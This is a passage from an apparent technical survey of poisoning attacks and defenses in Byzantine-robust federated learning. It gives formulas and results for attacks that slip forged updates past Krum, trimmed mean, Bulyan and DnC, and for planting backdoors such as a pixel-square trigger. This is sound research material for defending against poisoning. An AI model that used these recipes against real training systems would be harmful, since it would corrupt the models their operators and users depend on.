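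Trimmed mean discards the wrong values. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the ten malicious values at +1 standard deviation move the median of all 51 to about +0.3. The server keeps the 31 values closest to that median, including all ten malicious ones. The 20 values it discards are all honest, and about 14 of them come from the low side, where they would have offset the attack. This shifts the trimmed mean by about half a standard deviation.

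An error of this size would hardly matter in a single round, but it recurs in the same direction every round. Over 100 rounds, one honest worker's independent errors add up to about 10 standard deviations, because most of them cancel out, while a constant shift of half a standard deviation adds up to 50 standard deviations. A rule applied to each round separately cannot detect this accumulation. El-Mhamdi and colleagues later countered the attack by combining such rules with momentum, a running average of each worker's gradients.

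### What happened to accuracy

Baruch and colleagues trained the same networks that El Mhamdi and colleagues had used to test Bulyan. The CIFAR-10 network reached 59.6 percent accuracy without an attack. They scored each run by its best accuracy in any round, even if the run later collapsed.

The paper reports that accuracy "dropped by" 66 percent under Krum, 52 percent under Bulyan, 45 percent under trimmed mean and 28 percent under plain averaging. These must be relative falls, since a model at 59.6 percent cannot lose 66 percentage points. In another experiment, the paper calls a fall from 59.6 to 52.5 percent a 12 percent degradation, which is correct only in relative terms. The accuracies below are calculated from the reported falls, and the shifts assume normally distributed noise.

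| Rule | Relative fall in accuracy | Accuracy left | Shift of the aggregated update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | about 20% | 1.0 standard deviation |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% | about 0.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% | about 0.5 |
| Plain averaging | 28% | about 43% | about 0.2 |

Guessing among the ten classes would give 10 percent accuracy. The larger the shift a rule lets through, the more accuracy the model loses. A separate experiment supports this explanation. Baruch and colleagues had all the workers shift their values while the server averaged them, so the full shift reached the model. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28.4 percent with a shift of half a standard deviation and 20.9 percent with a shift of one standard deviation, close to the results for trimmed mean and Krum.

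Even when 5 percent of the workers (two or three machines) were malicious, accuracy under Krum fell by a third. At 10 percent, accuracy under the other defenses also fell substantially.

MNIST was more resistant, with accuracy falling only from 96.1 to 82.4 percent when all the workers shifted by one standard deviation. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference to honest workers' updates varying less on an easier task, where they soon agree on the direction of the gradient and leave the attacker less room. With 12 malicious workers and a shift of 1.5, the defenses ranked the same on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, with Krum worst and averaging best.

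### Backdoors within the same range

Baruch and colleagues consider a collapse in accuracy a less interesting goal than a backdoor, because the server operator will notice the collapse and can respond, for instance by excluding groups of workers and watching what changes. A backdoor doesn't cause a collapse that would alert the operator. The attacker looks for an update that teaches the model the backdoor while keeping every parameter within *z* standard deviations of the mean.

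In each round, the malicious workers start from their estimate of the mean and train the model on images with the attacker's chosen labels. They minimize the sum of two terms. The first measures how badly the model performs on the backdoor. The second divides each parameter's change by z · σⱼ, squares it and adds up the results, so small changes within the permitted range add little to the loss and larger ones add much more. The attacker then clips any parameter still outside the range to its nearest edge. With 12 of 51 workers malicious, a *z* of only 0.2 was enough for the backdoor to work.

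In one test, the backdoor was a five-by-five square of bright pixels in the upper left corner of an image. The attacker wanted the model to assign any image with this square to class 0. The table gives the accuracy Baruch and colleagues measured on normal images, then the share of images with the square that the model assigned to class 0.

| Rule | Normal images, MNIST | Normal images, CIFAR-10 | Square put in class 0, MNIST | Square put in class 0, CIFAR-10 |
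|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1% | 59.6% | – | – |
| Plain averaging | 96.0% | 59.1% | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3% | 55.6% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 95.2% | 52.5% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 95.3% | 51.9% | 99.9% | 84.3% |

On MNIST, an almost perfect backdoor got past all three defenses while lowering ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points. Someone who knows what accuracy to expect could notice a drop that large, but a server operator training a model for a new task may not know.

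In a second test, the attacker tried to make the model assign a single training image to the next class in the list. The model did so more than 95 percent of the time during training, including in the rounds with the best overall accuracy. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than one point on MNIST and by at most 5.4 points on CIFAR-10. The published version of *A Little Is Enough* adds CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes, where the backdoors also reduced ordinary accuracy.

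### Why averaging did best and is still unsafe

Averaging performed best because it discards no updates. Each of the ten malicious workers in the CIFAR-10 test contributed one fifty-first of the average, so when all ten shifted their updates by one standard deviation, the average moved by about 0.2 standard deviations. That error is the malicious share of workers multiplied by the spread of the honest updates, which is the same order of error that Yin and colleagues had proved unavoidable. The robust rules did worse because they gave the malicious updates more than their share of influence. The published abstract says the defenses consistently selected malicious workers and discarded legitimate ones.

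This advantage disappears when the attacker prepares for averaging. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one malicious worker can make the mean equal any value. For an attacker who does not know which rule the server uses, Baruch and colleagues suggest having one malicious worker send a huge update to break averaging while the rest send the small shift. If the server averages, the huge update determines the result. A robust rule discards that update, but the small shifts still do damage.

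Averaging's resistance to the backdoor also depended on the attack's settings. In another MNIST experiment, Baruch and colleagues raised *z* to 1 and gave the backdoor more weight in the loss. The model trained with averaging then classified 95.6 percent of ordinary images correctly and put every image with the square in the attacker's class. Averaging could dilute the backdoor at the milder settings in the table, but an attacker who expects averaging has no reason to use them.

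Comparing against the undefended baseline is still useful because it shows when a defense itself causes the damage. On CIFAR-10, each of the three defenses made this particular attack more damaging. Without the baseline, all three would appear to provide partial protection, with trimmed mean the best of them.

### Was the result a tautology?

One NeurIPS reviewer, playing devil's advocate, summed up the paper as "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work" and asked whether this was a tautology. The reviewer is right as a matter of logic, since a theorem that assumes low noise guarantees nothing when the noise is high, and no experiment is needed to show that.

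The hypothesis, however, is about the honest workers. The attackers stayed within the defenses' threat models, with no more malicious workers than the rules allowed and no more knowledge than the designers had granted them. The hypothesis failed because honest workers computing ordinary updates for standard tasks disagreed too much. According to the published abstract, the variance was high enough to break it even on MNIST, about the easiest task in the field. No theorem could have shown this, because it depends on what real gradients look like.

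The same reviewer reasonably asked for much more evidence on this point. In the first version of the paper, the main evidence for high variance is that the attack succeeded. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the variance directly a year later, in the 400 runs in which Krum's condition almost never held.

The charge of tautology fits trimmed mean and Bulyan less well than Krum, because the attack can succeed against them without breaking their assumptions or contradicting their proven error bounds. Bulyan's bound allows an error on the order of one standard deviation per coordinate, and the attack produced an error of about 0.8 standard deviations. The error rate for trimmed mean also includes an attacker term proportional to the spread of the honest workers' gradients. The mistake was to assume that errors within that spread are harmless, when a constant bias of that size can ruin training.

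The NeurIPS (2019) summary review called the attack a useful contribution but asked for a clearer threat model, noting that some of the defeated methods may still be robust in their original setting. That is true where honest updates agree closely, because the size of the shift is proportional to their spread. Very large batches reduce that spread, so a model trained with them might keep most of its accuracy, though training would take more computation.

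Another reviewer objected that testing three models on small datasets, with one fixed arrangement of workers, was far from enough to validate an attack. The reviewer also noted that a defense based on redundant computation makes no assumption about how malicious workers behave, and asked whether the attack would break it. The criticism of scale is fair, because results on two small datasets cannot show how the attack performs on models with billions of parameters. However, the comparison between MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggests that the attack looks weaker on easy tasks than it would on harder ones.

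Other researchers have since adopted the attack as a standard test. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents its defense as the first to withstand both this attack and the one by Xie and colleagues. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) uses the attack with a fixed shift of one standard deviation, still on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a similar set of clothing images. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026), the attacker knows the aggregation rule and the honest updates, tries six multipliers between −2 and 2 in every round, and sends the update that moves the server's result farthest from the honest mean.

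## Attacks computed from the aggregation rule, and what knowing the rule is worth

The small-shift attack uses the same forged update whatever rule the server applies. An attacker that knows the rule can do better by treating the attack as an optimization problem. It can run the rule on its own computer, try out forged updates and keep the one that does the most damage. The two papers that developed this approach also tested attackers with less knowledge, so their results show how much each piece of knowledge helps.

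### Pushing every parameter the wrong way

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, look for the forged updates that move the model as far as possible against the direction training would have taken. Their workers send complete new parameters instead of gradients, which makes no difference for the rules they attack. In every round, malicious workers 1 to *f* solve this problem:

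maximize sᵀ(w − w′), where

w = F(w₁, …, wₙ) and w′ = F(w′₁, …, w′_f, w_{f+1}, …, wₙ).

F is the aggregation rule, wᵢ is what worker *i* would send if it behaved honestly, and w′ᵢ is what a malicious worker sends instead. The server's resulting model is w without the attack and w′ with it. The vector s has one entry per parameter, +1 if honest training would raise that parameter in this round and −1 if it would lower it. The inner product sᵀ(w − w′) grows as the attack moves parameters further against the direction honest training would move them.

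Fang and colleagues also tried maximizing the plain distance between w and w′. This worked well against Krum, but against trimmed mean and the median it was much weaker than the directed version.

Fang and colleagues simplify the search for Krum. The main forged update is the current model minus λ · s, where λ is a positive number, and the other malicious workers send near-copies to give it close neighbors. The attacker starts from an upper limit on λ and halves it until Krum selects the forgery. Trimmed mean requires no search. If honest training would raise a parameter, every malicious worker sends a value below the smallest honest one, and if it would lower the parameter, they send values above the largest. Fang and colleagues show that this is the best possible solution to their problem.

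### The largest harmful step that still works

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), start from the mean of the honest updates, choose a harmful direction and search for the most effective step in that direction. Every malicious worker sends

V = ḡ + γ · p,

and the attacker chooses γ to

maximize ‖ḡ − F(V, …, V, V_{f+1}, …, Vₙ)‖.

Here ḡ is the mean of the honest updates that the attacker knows, p is the harmful direction, and γ is the step size. V appears *f* times in the formula, once for each malicious worker, and V_{f+1} to Vₙ are the honest updates. The double bars denote length, so the attacker maximizes the distance between the honest mean and the server's result.

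For rules that select whole updates, the search has a simpler target. The attacker wants the largest γ at which Krum still selects V, or at which MultiKrum or Bulyan selects all *f* copies. The search starts with a large γ, lowers it when the rule doesn't make that selection and raises it when it does, and halves the adjustment each time.

The attacker has three candidates for p. The first is the negative of the mean honest update, scaled to length 1. The second keeps only the signs of that negative mean, so it pushes every parameter by the same amount. The third is the negative of the standard deviation of the honest updates on each coordinate, so it pushes hardest where honest workers disagree most.

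An attacker who does not know the rule cannot run it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give this attacker two substitutes, based on the idea that most robust rules discard updates far from the others:

- **Min-Max** takes the largest γ at which V is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
- **Min-Sum** takes the largest γ at which the squared distances from V to all honest updates add up to no more than the largest such total for an honest update.

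### A worked example against trimmed mean

Suppose seven workers each send a server a proposed change to one parameter, and two of the workers are malicious. The five honest values are 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, so honest training would raise the parameter by about 1.0. The server drops the two highest and two lowest of the seven values and averages the other three.

In Fang and colleagues' attack, s is +1, so both malicious workers send values below 0.6. The server drops these two forged values from the low end and the honest values 1.2 and 1.4 from the high end, which leaves 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.8. The attack has shifted the result by 0.2 because trimming removed honest values only from the high end. Sending −500 would shift it no further, since the server would still drop the forged values.

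In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's version, p is −1 and both malicious workers send 1.0 − γ. The server's result is 0.93 at γ = 0.1, 0.87 at 0.2, 0.83 at 0.3, and 0.8 at 0.4 and above.

Min-Max and Min-Sum do not use the aggregation rule, but both also give γ = 0.4. The most distant honest values, 0.6 and 1.4, are 0.8 apart, and a forged value of 0.6 is also 0.8 from 1.4. In this example, an attacker who does not know the rule is trimmed mean does as much damage as one who does. Given the same seven values, Krum would return 0.6, which is twice as far from the honest mean as trimmed mean's result.

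The example covers one round, and the largest deviation in one round is not always the most damaging over a whole training run. Fang and colleagues' attack on trimmed mean is optimal for their objective, but when Shejwalkar and Houmansadr ran it on CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy by 15.8 percentage points, compared with 45.8 for their own attack. They attribute much of the difference to the direction. Against MultiKrum on the same data, pushing in the direction of minus the standard deviation reduced accuracy by 36.8 points, while the other two directions reduced it by 14.2 and 16.3. This is probably because minus the standard deviation is negative on every coordinate in every round, so the errors accumulate as they do in the small-shift attack, whereas a direction based on signs flips whenever the honest mean changes sign.

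### When the attacker assumes the wrong rule

Fang and colleagues measured how well attacks work when the attacker knows less. The table below gives error rates, where higher means more damage, for a simple linear classifier on MNIST with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious, and moderately heterogeneous data. In the last two columns, the attacker sees only what its own 20 workers would have sent if they were honest.

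| Rule | No attack | Attacker knows rule and honest updates | Attacker knows rule only | Attack built for a different rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 80% | 72% | 13% (built for trimmed mean) |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 52% | 23% | 15% (built for Krum) |
| Median | 13% | 29% | 19% | 17% (built for Krum) |

An attack's success against Krum depended on knowing the rule. An attack built for trimmed mean sends values outside the range of the honest ones, and Krum discards them. The attack built for Krum did only a little damage to the other two rules.

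The attack on trimmed mean weakened most when the attacker could not see the honest workers' updates, because it then had to guess which way each parameter would have moved. It guesses from the updates its own workers would have sent if they were honest, then sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean of those updates, opposite the guessed direction. On a neural network trained on MNIST with 100 workers, the guesses were right for 76 percent of the parameters. Wrong guesses push the other 24 percent in a helpful direction, which would cancel about half of the attack if all parameters counted equally. The measured damage fits this estimate, as the error rate rose from 6 to 14 percent, compared with 23 percent when the attacker could see all the updates.

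Trimmed mean was still far better than no defense. In a smaller experiment with 6,000 images, the full-knowledge attack designed for trimmed mean raised that rule's error rate from 12 to 32 percent. The same attack raised the error rate of plain averaging from 10 to 69 percent.

### Four levels of knowledge

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared attackers who know both the aggregation rule and the honest updates, only one of the two, or neither. Attackers who don't know the honest updates compute substitutes from the data on their own workers. The table shows results on two data sets, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 50 workers, 10 of them malicious. FEMNIST contains the handwriting of 3,400 people, each treated as a separate worker. Twenty percent of these workers were malicious, and 60 workers took part in each round. AFA (adaptive federated averaging) is a rule that discards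 updates whose angle to a weighted average is unusual.

Each entry is the fall in the model's best accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over three runs. For attackers who do not know the rule, the entry is the largest fall caused by the small-shift attack, Min-Max or Min-Sum.

| Data and rule | Accuracy without attack | Rule and honest updates | Rule only | Honest updates only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
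| CIFAR-10, Krum | 53.5 | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-10, MultiKrum | 67.6 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Bulyan | 66.9 | 45.6 | 34.6 | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 67.7 | 45.8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 65.5 | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |
| CIFAR-10, AFA | 66.8 | 47.0 | 46.8 | 31.5 | 22.2 |
| FEMNIST, Krum | 69.3 | 30.0 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| FEMNIST, MultiKrum | 86.6 | 78.8 | 57.1 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
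| FEMNIST, Bulyan | 86.1 | 41.0 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
| FEMNIST, trimmed mean | 86.7 | 24.3 | 20.1 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| FEMNIST, median | 77.1 | 30.2 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 19.8 |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knows everything causes an average fall of about 43 points across the six rules. The average is 41 for an attacker who knows only the rule, 36 for one who knows only the honest updates, and 34 for one who knows neither. Knowing the rule therefore helps an attacker more than knowing the honest updates, but an attacker who knows neither still does nearly four-fifths as much damage as one who knows everything.

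The benefit of tailoring an attack varied widely between rules, which the averages don't show. Against the median, the generic attacks did almost as well as the tailored one. With 80 workers training on Purchase, a data set of shopping records, both the generic and tailored attacks reduced the model trained with Krum to random guessing. Against AFA on CIFAR-10, tailoring more than doubled the damage.

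The gap was widest for a defense that Fang and colleagues had proposed. It uses a small validation set to measure how much each update harms the aggregated model, then removes the most harmful ones. An attacker who knows this can have every malicious worker send the same enormous vector. Trimmed mean, which the defense uses to compute the aggregated model, discards that vector whether there are 15 copies or 16, so leaving one out changes almost nothing. Honest and forged updates then get nearly equal scores, and some forgeries survive. On Purchase, this attack lowered accuracy by 89.2 points, whether or not the attacker saw the honest updates. The best generic attack without the honest updates lowered it by 8.5 points, because generic attacks always stay close to the honest updates. The 89.2-point drop implies that the server in this test averaged the surviving updates. The original design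 passes the survivors to a robust rule, and trimmed mean would have removed such extreme values at that stage.

Seeing the honest updates helped the attacker little on CIFAR-10, where all workers drew their data from the same source. On FEMNIST, where one person's handwriting is hard to predict from another's, the tailored attack on Krum lowered accuracy by 30.0 points when the attacker saw the honest updates and by only 2.9 when it didn't. Seeing them matters especially against Krum because Krum returns a single update, so the attacker has to choose its malicious update precisely.

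The "neither" column somewhat overstates what an attacker could achieve without knowing the rule, because it takes the best of three generic attacks for each rule and such an attacker cannot tell which will be best. Against Krum on CIFAR-10, for instance, Min-Sum lowered accuracy by 30.2 points and Min-Max by only 13.7. An attacker who used Min-Sum against all six rules would have lowered accuracy by about 31 points on average.

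These attackers also know more than the label suggests. They don't know which rule the server uses, but they know what robust rules usually look like, and they use the harmful direction that worked best against the largest number of known ones. The results therefore show how much it helps to hide which published rule the server uses, but they don't estimate the benefit of hiding an entirely new kind of rule.

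An attacker who knows the rule can simulate a small training run, try each direction and use the most damaging one. With 20 malicious workers, it can simulate 20 honest participants and 4 malicious ones. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that the directions ranked the same in the simulated run as in the real one. The choice of direction can determine whether the attack works at all. Against Krum on MNIST, the sign direction reduced accuracy by 24.1 points, while the reversed mean raised it by 4.7 points.

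### Divide-and-Conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a defense in the same paper, Divide-and-Conquer (DnC). It relies on the fact that forged updates which all push the same way stretch the cloud of updates in that direction. The server works as follows:

1. It picks a random subset of the coordinates (10,000 in the experiments), because the full calculation would be too expensive.
2. On these coordinates, it subtracts the mean of all updates from each one.
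3. It finds the direction in which the centered updates vary most.
4. It scores each update by its squared inner product with that direction and removes those with the highest scores, about as many as there are malicious workers.
5. It can repeat this with other random subsets. It then averages the updates that survived every time.

The accompanying theorem assumes that a share ε of the updates is malicious and that the variance of both honest and forged updates is at most σ² in any direction. The method can then separate the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. With 20 percent malicious, this is a distance of about 5.5σ.

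This explains why DnC can stop a shift that trimmed mean misses. Suppose honest noise is independent across coordinates, with standard deviation σ on each. A shift of one σ looks ordinary on any one coordinate, but over 10,000 coordinates it adds up to a vector of length 100σ, far above the threshold. Real gradient noise is less evenly spread, which raises the variance in some directions and makes the threshold harder to reach.

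The designers tested DnC against an adaptive attack of their own. The attacker knows the honest updates and everything about DnC except which coordinates it picks at random, and looks for the largest γ at which DnC keeps all the forged updates. With 20 percent malicious workers and data from a single source, this was the strongest attack they found.

| Data and network | Fall in accuracy with DnC, adaptive attack | Fall with the best earlier rule, strongest attack |
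|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Alexnet | 6.1 points | 36.8 points |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Purchase | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| MNIST | 1.9 | 2.5 |

DnC failed on FEMNIST, whose data is heterogeneous, a limitation its designers acknowledged. When the attacker knew the honest updates, Min-Sum cut accuracy from 86.6 to 7.3 percent, and the adaptive attack did about as much damage. Without that knowledge, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 12.7 points. Secrecy about the honest updates therefore protected the model. Hiding the aggregation rule would not have helped, because Min-Sum does not use it.

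The adaptive attack was also limited because all its malicious workers send the same update and the search varies only the size of the step. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) describes a simple attack outside that search. One malicious worker acts as a decoy and sends an update very far away in one direction. The others send updates a moderate distance away in a second direction at right angles to the first. The decoy determines the direction of greatest variance, so DnC scores updates only along that direction, removes the decoy and keeps the other malicious updates. Drawing several random subsets of coordinates does not help, because the attacker can choose two directions that remain at right angles on every subset.

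In a test on 1,000 gradient coordinates from a CIFAR-10 network, with 20 percent of the updates malicious, DnC kept all the forged updates except the decoy, and the error grew as the attacker increased the distances. The designers' adaptive attack was therefore not the strongest available, even for an attacker with the same knowledge. Choudhary and colleagues tested a single aggregation step, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy a full training run would lose. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *SpectralKrum* that an attacker who knows which directions a spectral defense treats as normal can confine its update to them.

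One remedy is to recompute the direction of greatest variance after each removal, as stronger spectral filters do. Their error bounds do not grow with the number of parameters, but finding that direction exactly takes time proportional to the cube of that number. Practical versions therefore split the updates into chunks and filter each one separately. The main attack by Choudhary and colleagues places a nearly maximal error in every chunk. With 20 percent of the updates corrupted, it reduced accuracy in several tests from over 80 percent to below 10, while earlier attacks reduced it by less than 5 percent.

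### Tuned attacks as standard tools

Testers no longer have to build such attacks by hand. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that includes tunable versions of two older attacks. Opt-ALIE tunes the small-shift attack, and Opt-IPM tunes the reversed-mean attack that Xie and colleagues used against Krum and the median. Each has one adjustable number, the attack factor. In every round, the software tries a range of factors against the aggregation rule under test and uses the one that moves the server's output farthest from the honest mean. This is Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's objective with a simpler search. The method assumes the attacker knows both the rule and the honest updates.

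Tuning one number cannot make up for choosing the wrong type of attack. In one example, 10 honest and 2 malicious workers trained on highly heterogeneous data, with a trimmed mean that also clipped large updates and mixed each update with its nearest neighbors. The model did well under Opt-ALIE but poorly under two other attacks. González and colleagues therefore run a set of attacks, record the best accuracy the model reaches under each, and report the lowest of these figures. This prevents a defense from looking good because of one favorable test, but the result is a worst case only over the attacks included. A test of DnC, for example, would need to include a decoy attack. Because it uses each run's best accuracy, the measure can also miss a model that learns well and then collapses.

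### Attackers who do not coordinate

All the attacks described so far assume that malicious workers cooperate, usually by sending identical updates. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) consider this unrealistic for large systems, because controlling 20 percent of a million phones would mean running a network of 200,000 hijacked devices, and firewalls might detect their communication. In their attack, each malicious device works alone, using only its own data and the models the server sends out each round. It does not know the aggregation rule or see any other worker's update.

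The device first trains honestly and obtains new parameters φ. It then sends

φ − μ · φ/‖φ‖.

The number μ sets the size of the step. The device estimates it from the changes between successive global models, on the assumption that these changes indicate how much honest updates vary. For each parameter, it takes the median of the past changes and adds four times their typical deviation from that median. It uses the length of the resulting vector as μ. In a second version, the device replaces φ/‖φ‖ with the signs of φ, scaled to length 1.

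The paper defines φ as the complete list of trained parameters, so the formula shrinks the whole model toward zero. This helps explain why the hijacked devices don't need to coordinate. All workers start the round from the same global model, so their trained parameters are similar, and the hijacked devices push in nearly the same direction. They also calculate the same μ because the server sends them all the same sequence of models.

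Mouri and colleagues compared this attack with coordinated ones, using 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. The entries are drops in accuracy, in percentage points. Fang and colleagues' attack uses knowledge of the aggregation rule, while Min-Max and Min-Sum do not. All three can use the honest updates computed by every malicious worker.

| Data and rule | Fang and colleagues' attack | Better of Min-Max and Min-Sum | XFED, no coordination |
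|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, median | 14.3 | 12.5 | 12.2 |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 21.3 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| MNIST, MultiKrum | 11.9 | 10.3 | 12.5 |
| Purchase, median | 7.1 | 35.5 | 36.3 |
| Purchase, trimmed mean | 21.1 | 36.1 | 43.4 |
| Purchase, MultiKrum | 17.6 | 16.9 | 17.5 |

Against these older rules, XFED roughly matches the coordinated generic attacks and sometimes beats them. The tailored attack did more damage than XFED to the median and trimmed mean on MNIST, so the paper's broader claim that XFED outperforms all existing attacks by substantial margins in almost all cases does not hold for these rules.

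XFED succeeded most clearly against newer defenses that group or filter updates and then average the rest. On MNIST it caused a loss of 80.1 points under Clipped-Clustering, 81.2 under SignGuard and 79.2 under FLAME. The loss under plain averaging was 81.4 points, so these three defenses provided almost no protection. The median, trimmed mean and MultiKrum prevented most of the damage, and FLTrust, which compares updates with a gradient computed on trusted data, limited the loss to 7.4 points. Mouri and colleagues did not test DnC.

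The attack doesn't require communication, but an attacker still has to compromise a fifth of the workers to reproduce most of these results. On MNIST, however, 5 percent was enough to defeat several of the filtering defenses.

The same attack can produce very different results in different papers, so comparisons across papers need caution. Mouri and colleagues and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr both ran Fang and colleagues' attack against trimmed mean on MNIST, with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious, and no access to the honest workers' updates. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points in the first study and 1.7 points in the second. The two teams used different networks and training settings, and one averaged accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds while the other took the best round. The gap between their results is larger than most of the differences that either paper reports between attackers who know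 the rule and attackers who do not.

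## Defenses that use past updates or trusted data

The rules described so far use only the updates from a single round. Later defenses also gave the server a record of each worker's past updates or a small, clean dataset of its own. This extra information fixed some weaknesses but required new assumptions about the workers, and attackers later exploited several of those assumptions.

### What one round cannot reveal

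*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that an aggregation rule with no memory of past rounds cannot fully protect training. The proof compares two situations that look identical to the server. Suppose 100 workers train a one-parameter model, and in every round about 90 send 0 and about 10 send −3.

In the first situation, all the workers are honest, and each has a one-in-ten chance per round of drawing rare data that produces −3. The true gradient is then −0.3, and the server should follow it. In the second situation, the same ten malicious workers send −3 every round, and the true gradient is 0. A rule that looks only at the current list of values must get at least one of these situations wrong. Over many rounds, a server that knows which worker sent each value can distinguish them, because the workers sending −3 change from round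 to round only in the first situation.

For a bowl-shaped loss, however long training lasts, the final loss exceeds its minimum by at least on the order of δσ²/μ, where δ is the malicious share, σ² is the variance of an honest gradient, and μ measures how sharply the bowl curves. This result covers Krum, the median, trimmed mean and Bulyan.

The small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues works by this kind of accumulation. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) ran it against trimmed mean in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, then ran it again with the sign of the shift reversed every other round. Each forgery was as large as before, but training now converged normally.

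Memory helps only if the same workers stay malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the attacker can use different workers in each round, their lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Chen, Su and Xu had allowed for such an attacker in 2017, so the defenses with memory protect against a weaker attacker than theirs. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance to stop attackers from posing as new workers, which is practical for a group of hospitals but much harder for millions of phones. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024), which analyzes workers that switch sides, notes that a worker's old misbehavior can still affect training after the worker has become honest, until the server's memory no longer covers it.

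### Worker momentum

The simplest form of memory needs no change to the aggregation rule. Each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients, called its momentum, instead of the latest gradient:

mₜ = (1 − β) · gₜ + β · mₜ₋₁.

Here gₜ is the new gradient, and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9 the average covers roughly the last ten rounds, and with β = 0.99 roughly the last hundred. As long as the true gradient changes slowly, averaging reduces the standard deviation of an honest worker's values to about 23 percent of its original size with β = 0.9 and 7 percent with β = 0.99. In the example with a million parameters, the length of the noise in an honest update shrinks from 10 to about 2.3 or 0.7, respectively.

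A malicious shift in the same direction every round does not average out. At β = 0.9, a shift that used to be one standard deviation from the honest mean, and so looked ordinary, is now more than four standard deviations away. The attacker has to make the shift much smaller to stay hidden.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues had observed the benefit in experiments. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum removes the permanent error when the server combines it with a suitable robust rule. The average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is then at most of the order

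√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) ),

which approaches zero as T grows.

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* extends this kind of guarantee to many of the older rules. It calls a rule F resilient if, for every group S of n − f updates,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖ ≤ λ · (largest distance between two updates in S),

where x̄_S is the group's mean. One of these groups consists of honest workers, so the result always lies close to an honest mean if honest updates lie close together. A smaller λ means a tighter limit. With 25 workers, 5 of them malicious, no rule can have a λ below 0.25. Averaging the most tightly clustered group gives 0.5. In a large model, trimmed mean and a variant of Krum both have a λ of about 2.2, and the median has one of about 5.6.

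Any such rule, combined with momentum, converges as long as fewer than half the workers are malicious. The theorem requires a smooth loss and honest gradients that are correct on average and have limited variance. Unlike Krum's theorem, it does not require the noise to be small compared with the gradient. The proof works because the honest workers' momentums move closer together as training proceeds, which increasingly limits what the attacker can do. The proof also has to account for honest workers' updates lagging behind the true gradient, because momentum includes gradients from earlier versions of the model.

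The theorem assumes that all honest workers draw from the same data source and that the same workers are malicious throughout training. It guarantees only that the gradient eventually becomes small. As with Krum, this does not ensure a useful model after a training run of ordinary length.

### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a new rule, centered clipping, that uses the server's own history. The server starts from the previous round's result, v, and limits how far any worker can pull it:

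new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖).

If worker *i*'s update xᵢ lies within a distance τ of v, the server uses it unchanged. Otherwise, the server shortens the difference xᵢ − v to length τ and keeps its direction. In the first five-worker example, the values for one parameter were −9, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. If the previous result was 1.0 and τ is 0.5, the server shortens the malicious worker's difference from −10 to −0.5. The other four differences sum to zero, so the server gets 1.0 − 0.5/5 = 0.9.

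Centered clipping discards no worker's update, so it also avoids a failure that can occur without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained with 16 honest workers on a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before. Gradients from rare classes looked like outliers, so rules based on the median reached only 75 percent accuracy, which was the two most common classes' share of the data. Centered clipping was not limited to that accuracy.

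Centered clipping's guarantee covers a malicious share of at most 10 percent, a limit its designers did not try to optimize. Their main experiments, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, went well beyond it, with 5 malicious workers for most attacks and 11 for the reversed-mean attack of Xie, Koyejo and Gupta. With momentum, centered clipping did best in almost every test, and it performed nearly as well as training without attackers under the two attacks designed to hide among honest updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy* objects that, to set τ, the server needs to know the variance of honest updates in advance and have a starting point whose error it can bound.

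### An attack centered on the clipping point

Clipping is centered on the update the server applied in the previous round, and every worker can work out that update. The server sends out the new model each round, so a worker that knows the step size can recover it by subtracting the old model from the new one. Özfatura and colleagues built an attack that uses this information.

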